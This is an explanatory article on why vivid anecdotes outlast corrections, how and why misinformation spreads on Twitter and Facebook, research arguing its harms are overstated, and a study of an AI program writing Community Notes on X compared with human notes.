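Participants had not simply missed the correction. They had to pass a comprehension test before starting, and Musolff and colleagues repeated the experiment in several versions, making the correction harder to overlook or changing its timing.

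| Version of the experiment | Residue after bare recommendation | Residue after story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Correction on the same screen as the question | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Participants confirm that they read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| No estimate before the correction | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Participants know about the irrelevance beforehand | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
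| Neutral stories | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Most surprisingly, people who were warned in advance that a story was about another company still moved towards it by 3.5 points.

In the neutral stories, the analyst still gave a verdict but followed it with bland facts, such as the company having offices in several locations. These stories left no statistically significant extra residue, and Musolff and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a story's positive or negative content. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error around the 0.9-point difference reaches 2.4 points, as large as the difference the original stories produced in text.

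They propose that a vivid story prompts people to imagine the company, which brings similar companies to mind and shifts what they generally expect. Suppose praise for the leadership moves someone's starting point from 50% to 54%, and the recommendation then moves them to 62%. On learning that the analyst meant another company, they subtract the 8 points they added for the recommendation but keep the 4 from the praise, because 54% now feels like where they began.

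In a further experiment with 1,000 people, participants described each company aloud after the correction. Software rated the emotional tone of their voices, and the difference between positive and negative recommendations was about twice as large after stories as after bare recommendations. Participants also said they could picture the company more vividly after stories. They were more confident in their estimates after irrelevant stories (41.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 37.6), even though these estimates were further from the right answer.

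Most of the story's extra remaining influence came from people who admitted that it had influenced them, so being aware of the influence did not enable them to undo it. Those who denied any influence still shifted by about 1 point after a story, although the difference between the story and the bare recommendation was only marginally significant in this group.

Four points out of 100 is a small shift that would rarely change a decision on its own. Musolff and colleagues reply that the shift should have been zero, and that their stories were short, generic and about companies nobody had heard of. After a correction, a rumour about a reader's own town could have a larger remaining effect, or a smaller one because people already know things about their town and a story would shift their expectations less. The experiments show that a story can still have some effect after people have seen and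 understood a correction, but they don't measure how large that effect would be for a real rumour or how long it would last. Musolff and colleagues suggest that corrections might work better if they were stories themselves.

### When statistics persuade more

Stories have the advantage only on some subjects. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on how persuasive anecdotes and statistics are. Anecdotes had more influence when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected the reader personally, and statistics had more when it was low. According to a news release from the University of Texas at Arlington, where two of the researchers work, people rely more on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable (Booth, *UTA study*, 2020).

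The product-review experiment fits this pattern, because nobody had much at stake and statistics influenced the first estimates slightly more than stories did. The story about the doctor who died after a vaccination is at the other extreme, because it involved death, health and a choice that most of its readers were about to make. A misleading anecdote about trade figures would have much less of an advantage. The meta-analysis may still overstate how persuasive statistics are on calm subjects, since any study that measured belief straight after reading would have missed the advantage that stories gain by the next day.

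### Why a persuader might choose an anecdote

An advocate can have good reason to use an anecdote even when everyone in the audience reasons correctly. *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026) models an advocate who wants to persuade a diverse, sceptical public to support a policy. Demographic ties link people's outcomes under the policy, so one person's experience gives some indication of another's. The advocate can present a single case or an average.

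Everyone responds more strongly to an average than to a single case, which Bardhi and Bobkova call the umbrella effect. But single cases vary more than averages, so a single case is more likely to be very favourable, which they call the wild-card effect. An anecdote is the better choice if an advocate needs to convince only a narrow part of the public.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the public consists of two equal groups, and everyone within a group fares alike. The policy's effects on the two groups follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, and people will support the policy only if the evidence raises their expectations by at least one standard deviation. An average over both groups persuades everyone about 10% of the time. An anecdote about one person from the first group persuades that group about 16% of the time and the other group almost never. An advocate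 should therefore use the anecdote to win over only the first group and the average to win over both. Bardhi and Bobkova find that an advocate who can also choose how many people to average over does best with a local statistic, which covers somewhat more people than the advocate has to convince.

In this model, it is reasonable for readers to respond to the anecdote, because they can learn about their own prospects from a case involving someone like them. On social media, though, people usually know how a case turned out before they decide to post it. Millions of people were getting vaccinated in early 2021, so anyone who wanted a case like the doctor's only had to wait for one. Readers who treat such a case as randomly selected will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

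### Why people share

Many people share links that they haven't opened. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, people hadn't clicked on the link. They did this more often with politically extreme links and links that matched their own politics. Some may have read the article elsewhere, but the habit hurts sourced claims in particular, because their evidence is behind the link, while an anecdote is usually complete in the post.

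Gordon Pennycook and David Rand attribute careless sharing to inattention. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook and colleagues found that people were willing to share false headlines that they apparently could have identified as false if asked. When participants first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline, their discernment in choosing what to share nearly tripled. As *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out, such a reminder should do little if people already know that a headline is false and share it anyway, so its success supports the inattention account.

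Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, blame habit instead. They argue that platforms reward sharing with attention until people share posts on sight, without much thought. According to Madrid (2023), writing for the University of Southern California, the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits spread about 30% to 40% of the false news in the research. If habit is the cause, accuracy reminders should do little for these people. One of the studies tested this, but reviewers for Transparent Replications found many problems when they tried to reproduce its results from the original data and code (*Report #12*). The idea is plausible, but that test is weak support for it.

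Outrage is a third possible explanation. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets, mostly classifying them by source quality. Links to low-quality sources drew more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, even when the same users had posted both. In an experiment with fact-checked headlines, participants were more willing to share those that provoked outrage, and the effect was equally strong for true and false headlines. Outrage did not significantly affect how well a separate group of participants distinguished true headlines from false ones. Outrage therefore seems to encourage sharing whether or not a story is true, which helps low-quality sources because they provoke it more often.

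McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people share outrageous claims to signal loyalty to a group or take a moral stand, and a claim can serve either purpose even if it is false. Someone caught sharing a falsehood can say they only meant it was outrageous if true. On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions also had more shares from people who hadn't opened them, but other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern, so this part of the evidence isn't specific to outrage.

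These explanations lead to different predictions about what would help:

| Explanation | What should reduce the sharing of poor claims | What should have little effect |
|---|---|---|
| People share without opening the link | A prompt to read the article first | Better evidence inside the article |
| People forget to consider accuracy | A reminder about accuracy | Lessons in spotting falsehoods they can already spot |
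| People share out of habit | A change in what earns likes and attention | An occasional reminder about accuracy |
| People share to express outrage | Another way to express the same loyalty or anger | A reminder about accuracy, or a fact-check |

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that some people share misinformation because they believe it, and others because they find it entertaining or expect social rewards. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same person.

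Experiments that ask people what they would share can also overstate how much they actually share. *Who shares fake news on social media?* reports an experiment in which people in sub-Saharan Africa saw a false article about vaccines and infertility. About 52% said they were willing to post it on Facebook, but only about 14% did when given the chance moments later.

Nearly all this research uses headlines and links, so it covers unsourced anecdotes only indirectly. The inattention account probably applies least to these anecdotes. Accuracy reminders work by getting people to use what they already know, and readers know very little that would help them judge a story about a stranger's cat.

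### The cost of checking

Anyone can write an anecdote in a minute, but checking it can easily take hours, because somebody has to find the people involved, contact the authorities, look for records and write up the result. In the Springfield case, reporters had to work back through a chain of hearsay. McLoughlin and colleagues describe fact-checking individual articles as costly and difficult to scale, and an anecdote may lack the publisher and named subject that an article has.

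If a false story takes one minute to write and four hours to check, a person who invents stories for an hour a day creates enough work for thirty full-time fact-checkers. These numbers are assumptions, and the comparison overstates the problem. Most invented stories never reach an audience, so nobody needs to check them. Anyone can also link to a finished check in seconds when the same rumour returns. The difference in time matters most for new and local stories, which nobody has checked before.

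*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* found that people are more willing to share a claim they have seen before, apparently because repetition makes it seem more accurate. While fact-checkers are still making phone calls, each new copy of a rumour may make readers who recognise it a little more inclined to believe it and pass it on.

### How readers and ranking reinforce each other

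Based on the memory findings, a reader who sees one story and one statistic will probably remember the story better, whichever the feed ranks first. But ranking helps determine how many people see each post. Sharing depends more on the platform than memory does. If Ceylan and colleagues are right that likes and attention build the habit of sharing, a platform could weaken that habit by rewarding something else.

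McLoughlin and colleagues describe a loop in which posts that express outrage get more likes and shares, which leads users to express more outrage and ranking systems to amplify it. William Brady, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024) that algorithms and human psychology are both to blame.

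Even people who object to a false story can help it spread. The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that a ranking system may promote an article because users are angry that it contains misinformation. X's formula rewards predicted replies, so a rumour can reach more people if the system expects angry replies pointing out that it is false.

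## The view that the damage is overstated

A good story may do better in feeds and be easier to remember than verified information, yet still do little harm. Some researchers argue that people exaggerate how far false claims spread, how many users see them and how much they change beliefs. They also argue that people reject true news more often than they accept false news, so a campaign to make everyone more suspicious could itself do harm.

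### How far false claims spread on Twitter

The usual evidence that falsehood travels faster than truth is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). Vosoughi and colleagues looked for Twitter replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and collected all of that tweet's retweets. The data cover about 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and its retweets, from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. They counted any claim in a tweet as news, whether or not the tweet had a link, so their data can include anecdotes.

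True claims rarely drew in more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely drew in between 1,000 and 100,000, counting only people who tweeted or retweeted the claim. The researchers had no data on who merely saw it. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. People who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so large accounts don't explain the difference. Neither do automated accounts, which sped up true and false claims about equally.

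Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty plays a part in the spread of false rumours. They compared rumours with a sample of the tweets that users had seen in the 60 days before retweeting a rumour, and false rumours differed more from those earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. They do not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

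The study's sampling method could have distorted the comparison. A tweet entered the main dataset only if someone had replied with a link to a fact-checking site, and ordinary true news rarely gets such a reply. To test for this, three students checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. This makes it unlikely that fact-checkers' choices produced the finding. But a rumour-detection program had selected the second sample, so it too provides little evidence about news that nobody would call a rumour.

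Comparing cascades can also mislead about a claim's total reach. If ten people post the same claim independently, it has ten cascades. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, so a true claim could reach many people through many small cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones. They consider that study inconclusive because its sample was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013.

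### Cascades of equal size

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false cascades were larger than true ones and also deeper, meaning they passed through longer chains of people. This suggested that falsehood spreads from person to person in a distinctive way. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared only true and false cascades of equal size from the same data, and almost all the structural differences disappeared.

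A simple model shows why. Suppose each person who shares a claim leads $R$ more people to share it, on average, with $R$ below 1. Counting the first post, the average size of a cascade is:

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

The average cascade has 5 people if $R$ is 0.8 and 10 if $R$ is 0.9. The average number of people at the tenth step is $R^{10}$, or about 0.11 and 0.35 respectively. A small rise in $R$ therefore makes cascades larger and deeper, even though each person passes the claim on in the same way. In one standard version of the model, where the number of new sharers per person follows a Poisson distribution, cascades of equal size have the same mix of shapes whatever the value of $R$.

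Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news may spread by much the same process, with false news being more infectious. Their result does not overturn the finding that false cascades were larger, which matters most for reach. It does remove a reason to think that platforms need special methods to break up long chains of sharing, because anything that makes people less likely to pass on a false claim should also shorten those chains.

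Another reason to distrust the findings about depth is that Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original poster, even if the user found the tweet through someone else's retweet. Researchers therefore have to infer the chain of retweets, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the room for error grows with the size of the cascade. Counting the people in a cascade doesn't require this inference, so the finding about size is more reliable.

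### A larger record from Facebook

Facebook records whose post each user reshares and how many people see each post. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, used these records to study about a billion posts that American adults shared between July 2020 and February 2021. They had detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 shares. Fact-checkers working with Meta had rated about 114,000 of these posts, or content matching them, false.

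| Posts with at least 100 shares | All posts | Posts rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of shares | 919 | 682 |
| Posts by Pages that reached 100,000 views | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| Posts by individual users that reached 100,000 views | 8.2% | 2.7% |

Facebook Pages are the accounts that companies, celebrities and news organisations use, and they can have unlimited followers. González-Bailón and colleagues found that false posts got fewer views than others. When they compared posts with the same number of shares, the false ones had spread more slowly, which contradicts the Twitter result on speed. The false posts had also travelled through longer chains, so the structural difference that Juul and Ugander explained away on Twitter appeared on Facebook.

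Facebook's moderation probably accounts for part of this. Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false content lost visibility, but individual users did not face the same penalty. Most false posts therefore came from individuals, who had 495 friends on average, compared with 17,956 followers for the average Page. Before the election, Facebook also introduced emergency measures against viral falsehoods. Daily views of widely shared false posts fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before election day, then rose again afterwards. The study can't prove that moderation caused the fall, but public interest in politics would normally have pushed views up.

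The two studies also made different comparisons. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false claims with true claims that people had doubted enough to check. González-Bailón and colleagues compared false posts with everything else on Facebook, including posts by celebrities with huge followings. When they adjusted for who had started each post, its subject and the kind of people who shared it, false posts had more shares than similar posts. A false claim may therefore spread further than a true one from the same kind of account, even though false claims as a group reach fewer people than the rest of Facebook's content.

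### Who sees false claims

Even a claim that spreads easily from person to person does limited harm if few people see it. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that three assumptions in public debate are wrong: that the average person sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of wider social problems such as polarisation. They reviewed behavioural research and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low overall and mostly limited to a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to look for it.

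More recent data from Meta support them. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much content all active American adults on the two platforms saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The average user saw relatively little, and a small group saw much of it. González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of Facebook users generated most of the content that fact-checkers rated false.

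Budak and colleagues still want platforms held to account for what the most exposed users see, because real-world harm is most likely among those users. This is a different policy from warning the whole public. They also say that the harm may be worse in countries outside the United States and Western Europe, but data on those countries are scarce.

Researchers may also be underestimating how much social media contributes to misinformation exposure. *Multi-Platform Referrers of Misinformation* (Dahlke, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of exposure have linked visits to misinformation with social media only when they come directly after a visit to a social media site. If someone sees a rumour on Facebook and then searches for it, such a study would count any false article they open as coming from the search engine.

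### True stories that mislead

A more serious objection is that the sceptics counted the wrong content. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who studied vaccine links on Facebook, agree that people saw few outright falsehoods. But they dispute that this made Facebook harmless, because they estimate that unflagged links had 46 times the total effect of flagged ones.

As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains, the researchers began with randomised experiments. They showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. One quality reliably predicted the effect: how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers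 then used ratings from members of the public and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 links in the data. Finally, they combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link. In simplified form, the total impact is:

$$I = \sum_j e_j v_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the predicted effect of headline $j$ on one person who sees it, and $v_j$ is the number of people who saw it.

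The links drew 2.7 billion views in total. Links that fact-checkers had flagged accounted for 0.3% of those views, and links to low-credibility sites for 5.1%. The Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor drew 54.9 million views, so the flagged links together would have needed to be more than six times as persuasive per view to have the same effect. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably read only the headline.

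Penn Engineering reports an estimate that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points. The 46-fold gap between unflagged and flagged content implies an effect of only about 0.05 points for flagged falsehoods. By the researchers' rough calculation, about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the unflagged content. Allen's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025), a talk summary, puts the number of American Facebook users at about 233 million. A fall of 2.3 points among them would be about 5.4 million people, so the estimate of 3 million makes sense if a little over half of those people would otherwise have been vaccinated.

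These figures depend on several assumptions. A survey participant who has to read a headline pays it more attention than someone scrolling past it, so the experiments may overstate the effect in a real feed. If they overstate it by the same proportion for every headline, the 3 million figure is too high but the 46-fold gap is unaffected. The calculation also assumes that effects add up, although a person's tenth alarming headline may affect them less than the first. And the experiments recorded intentions soon after reading, so they can't show whether the effect lasted until people had to book an appointment. Stories fade slowly from memory, so the effect of the doctor's story may have lasted longer than that of a headline about statistics.

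Facebook reduced the distribution of content that fact-checkers had rated false, so some of the flagged links might have reached many more people without fact-checking. The 0.3% figure therefore doesn't prove that false claims are naturally unpopular, or that a platform could drop fact-checking without harm.

Even with these qualifications, the gap is large enough that unflagged stories probably did more to discourage vaccination than flagged ones. That weakens the sceptics' case, since people who see few false claims may still see many misleading ones. It also changes what platforms and publishers should do. Allen suggests that platforms review posts from accounts with the largest followings first, and Rand advises editors to consider whether a headline will leave readers with a false belief, not just whether it is false.

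### Time on social media and what people believe

If social media made people worse at telling true claims from false ones, they should do worse when they use it more. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in two groups of Americans. They surveyed the first group five times around the 2020 presidential election, and the second about COVID-19, seven times between December 2020 and June 2021. Many participants let the polling company YouGov track the apps and websites they used, which gave usable data for 624 people in the election group and 1,010 in the COVID-19 group.

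Before each survey, the researchers picked news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. They turned the main claims into short statements, some true and some false, and participants rated how likely each was to be true. The researchers used these ratings to calculate a discernment score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.75 in both groups.

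They compared these scores with the use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, measured by time spent, visits and the number of separate hours in which a person opened each platform. None of the tracked measures had a statistically significant relationship with discernment. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both groups, as did people in the COVID-19 group who reported using Twitter more. But people are bad at reporting their own use, and the tracking data did not confirm either result. They also found no harmful effect among people who called a platform their most important source of news.

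The statistical model separates two comparisons. In its basic form it is:

$$y_{it} = \alpha + \beta_W (x_{it} - \bar{x}_i) + \beta_B \bar{x}_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s discernment in survey $t$, $x_{it}$ is their recent use of a platform, and $\bar{x}_i$ is their average use over the whole period. The coefficient $\beta_B$ measures how discernment differs between heavy and light users, while $\beta_W$ measures how a person's discernment changes when their own use does, for example when a woman who usually spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook spends 90 minutes a day for a week. The last two terms account for other stable differences between people and for random variation.

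Comparing each person with themselves over time removes the influence of traits that stay fixed during the study, such as education. If less educated people used Facebook more and also knew less about the news, that pattern would not show up in the within-person result as an effect of Facebook. If extra time on these platforms caused large, widespread and fairly immediate harm, this comparison should have shown it, but it did not.

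The study could still have missed other kinds of harm. As an election approaches, someone may spend more time on Twitter and also read more newspapers, and what they learn from the newspapers could hide Twitter's effect on them. A person who spends two hours a day on YouTube every month adds almost nothing to the within-person comparison, because their use never changes. The researchers measured use over the previous week or month, so they would miss a belief that formed over years. Time is also a crude measure of exposure, since an hour of family photos counts the same as an hour of vaccine rumours. An effect on the small group who see most false content could disappear in the average.

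The scoring also doesn't measure whether a true story misled someone. A participant who agreed that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination would get credit for accepting a true statement, even if the story had convinced them that vaccines were dangerous. Li, Bond and colleagues measured belief in specific claims, so their results are compatible with the harm that Allen, Watts and Rand estimated.

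### Experiments that reduce exposure

Experiments can get around some of these problems, because researchers decide who sees less. Li, Bond and colleagues describe two in which people left Facebook. In 2018, the political knowledge of people who stopped using it for a month became less accurate. In 2020, researchers measured knowledge of the news separately from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. People who left knew less about the news but were somewhat better at judging claims, and they believed three false claims slightly less. Facebook therefore seems to both inform and misinform people, so a study that combines the two effects in a single score could find no effect.

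Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues ran a more targeted trial over several months of the 2020 election. They cut content from untrustworthy sources in consenting participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. The result for that group is particularly useful to the sceptics because it counters the suggestion that averages hide harm to heavy consumers. The trial can't show what years of exposure had already done to those people, or what would happen if a platform removed the same content for everyone.

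Most of this evidence is American, but some comes from elsewhere. Nieman Lab's *Use of social media for news doesn't seem to increase false political beliefs* describes a survey of 1,750 people around Mexico's 2021 midterm elections, of whom 596 answered a second time. Sebastián Valenzuela, Carlos Muñiz and Marcelo Santos found no significant correlation between belief in political misinformation and getting news from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Instagram or WhatsApp. The lack of a significant correlation doesn't settle whether using social media for news causes false beliefs, but it makes the American results harder to dismiss as peculiar to the United States.

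The age of the data may matter more than the country. The main studies of belief and exposure used data from 2020 and 2021, when Facebook moderated content heavily and journalists constantly warned about false claims. Meta has since ended its American fact-checking partnerships. Li, Bond and colleagues acknowledge that the results could differ on platforms with less moderation or in periods of less scrutiny. Nobody has repeated their tests under the current rules.

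### Doubting what is true

The sceptics also argue that people are too doubtful of accurate information. Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined the results of experiments from 67 articles and found that people were worse at recognising true news as true than false news as false, according to Wack and Warren. Users of X likewise ask Grok about many posts that turn out to be accurate. If most of the news people see is true, excessive doubt could cause many more mistakes than gullibility does.

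Some interventions may make this worse. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage about misinformation in survey experiments. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made factual information seem less credible. Labels can have the opposite side effect. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning.

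The harm from losing trust in true news depends on how much of the news people see is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees 1,000 news items, 50 of them false. They believe 60% of the true items and 30% of the false ones, so they reject 380 true items and accept 15 false ones. A media-literacy course then lowers their belief in false items by 10 points and in true items by 2 points. They now accept 5 fewer false items but reject 19 more true ones. Their discernment, the gap between the two belief rates, has risen from 30 points to 38, yet they make 14 more mistakes.

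In general, such a course reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

$$q \, \Delta_F > (1 - q) \, \Delta_T$$

Here $q$ is the share of items that are false, and $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_T$ are the falls in belief in false and true items. When 5% of items are false, belief in false items must fall more than 19 times as much as belief in true ones to produce an improvement. For someone whose feed is half false, it only has to fall more than belief in true items. This supports Budak and colleagues' proposal to concentrate on the most exposed users.

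However, counting mistakes treats them all as equally harmful. Someone who believes a false claim about a medicine may stop taking it, while someone who doubts a true report about a trade agreement may lose nothing. Experiments also ask people to judge whether each item is true, which may make them more suspicious than they are when scrolling. Pfänder and Altay's finding is a good reason to measure how an intervention affects belief in true claims, but it is not enough to show that doubt does more harm than false belief.

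### How much of the evidence covers anecdotes

Unsourced anecdotes from ordinary users fall outside much of the sceptics' evidence, as they do in the studies of ranking.

| Evidence | Content that the researchers examined | Can it include an anecdote without a link? |
|---|---|---|
| Vosoughi and colleagues, and the reanalysis by Juul and Ugander | Claims in tweets that someone had checked | Yes, if someone checked it |
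| González-Bailón and colleagues | Facebook posts of any kind, including plain text, that fact-checkers rated false | Yes, if fact-checkers rated it false |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Pages, groups, websites and public accounts that repeatedly published misinformation | Only if one of these sources posted it |
| Allen, Watts and Rand | Widely viewed links about vaccines | No, although a linked news story can be an anecdote |
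| Li, Bond and colleagues | Claims from news stories with high engagement | Only if it became a prominent news story |

Judging posts and judging sources give very different results on Facebook. Individual users started 89% of the widely shared posts that fact-checkers rated false. González-Bailón and colleagues then kept only the false posts that also came from an untrustworthy source, meaning a Page, group or website with at least two false ratings. Users had started just 3% of those, because the list of sources did not cover users and most of their posts contain no link. The finding that people see little from untrustworthy sources is therefore almost no evidence of how often they see a false story from a friend or neighbour.

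Some of those stories reached a large audience. In one video, a woman complained that poll workers were handing out marker pens to invalidate people's ballots. Fact-checkers rated the video false, and users shared it about 115,000 times. A false text-only post about Kamala Harris's views on abortion got 468,000 shares. Fact-checkers found both of these, but the data also contain about 12 million widely shared posts that they never rated. Any true but unrepresentative stories, or personal experiences that nobody could check, are among those posts and are not separated from unrelated ones such as holiday photos.

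## The case for AI fact-checking at scale

Fact-checkers never rated those 12 million Facebook posts, and no realistic number of fact-checkers could have, because checking a story by hand takes much longer than writing one. Optimists about AI expect this to change. If software could check a claim for a few cents, minutes after somebody posts it, invented anecdotes would lose the advantage of being faster to write than to check. Readers might still remember the anecdote better than the fact-check, but fewer anecdotes would circulate without a fact-check beside them.

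*Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals by the research organisation Forethought for tools that help people judge what to trust, estimates that using AI to check a tweet and draft a note would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the American think tank R Street, assumes that a professional would need 20 minutes to two hours per note, which comes to about $18 to $110. Both estimates are guesses, but even the highest AI cost is less than a hundredth of the lowest professional cost.

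The saving depends on many readers sharing each check. Someone who paid for AI to check all 300 posts they scrolled past in a day would spend $3 to $30. A 10-cent note on a post with 10,000 readers costs a thousandth of a cent per reader.

### How one AI checker works

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe a checker that they built for Community Notes and released with its code and prompts. Both had helped write the earlier proposal to let AI models submit notes. Their program works in five steps:

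1. **Read the post.** X supplies a post that enough users have flagged as possibly misleading. The program collects its text, time, pictures or video stills, and any post that it quotes or answers.
2. **Search.** A version of Grok looks up the author and the replies for signs of a joke or a parody account. It then searches the web and X for evidence for or against the claim. The prompt asks for publishers on the left, centre and right, because raters with different politics will have to approve the note.
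3. **Decide whether to write.** GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, chooses between writing a note, judging that the post needs none, and judging that the evidence is too weak. It found that 29.0% of posts needed no note and that 6.9% had too little evidence.
4. **Write.** The same model drafts a note of under 280 characters, using only the evidence from the search and citing at least one link.
5. **Filter.** Software checks the length and whether the links work. A model supplied by X then estimates whether raters will think that the note addresses the claim without adding opinion.

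X labels the note as AI-written, and human contributors rate it under the usual rule. Because one model searches for evidence and another writes the note, anyone auditing a bad note can see whether the search missed the evidence or the writing model misused it.

The third step matters most for anecdotes because its instructions list personal experience and unverifiable claims among the reasons not to write a note. A post in which someone blames a vaccine for their own illness could therefore go without a note, even if thousands of readers drew a general conclusion from it.

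Some of the program's refusals were also mistaken. People later wrote notes on 45% of the posts for which it had found too little evidence, including 94% of those about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content. On 12% of these posts, at least one human note won enough support for X to display it. The evidence probably existed in such cases, but the program's tools could not find or use it.

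### Three months of notes on X

The program ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. Li and Bakker compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, whose political leanings they inferred from past ratings.

| Raters | AI notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes: average share of "helpful" ratings |
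|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Some raters are more generous than others, and the two kinds of note did not have the same raters. Li and Bakker therefore fitted a model that adjusts for differences between raters and between notes. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The estimated advantage of an AI note is:

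$$A(f) = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

Here $f$ is the rater's viewpoint, negative on the left and positive on the right, with neutral raters between −0.15 and 0.15. A rater at $f = 0$ scores AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100. The advantage is still 10 points at −0.5, but it falls to about 1 point at 0.5 and disappears at about 0.55. Since a note needs support from both sides, extra approval from the centre and left does little to help a note that lacks support from the right.

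Direct comparisons also show a modest advantage for AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the remaining cases.

Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources and less likely to call the notes biased. The advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and close to zero on AI-generated content. The program's main weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Among raters with criticisms, an average of 36.6% said that an AI note was unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes.

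### Why X displayed fewer of the AI notes

X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human notes, even though the AI notes were rated better. This is probably because the AI notes came later. The program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note appeared. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

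The number of ratings affects the score because X's formula pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero until there are enough ratings to outweigh the pull. In simplified form:

$$i_n \approx \frac{m}{m + \lambda}\, a$$

Here $a$ is the score the ratings alone would give, $m$ is the number of ratings, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good notes both have $a = 0.5$, that $\lambda$ is 10, and that X displays notes scoring at least 0.4. A note with 51 ratings then scores 0.42 and appears, while one with 22 ratings scores 0.34 and stays hidden.

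Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes on the same post, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scores recalculated using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

None of the last three differences is statistically significant. Late submission therefore probably explains most of the original gap. On equal terms, the AI notes roughly matched the human ones but did not clearly beat them. The most direct test compares notes written within an hour of each other, though it covers only 12% of the AI notes.

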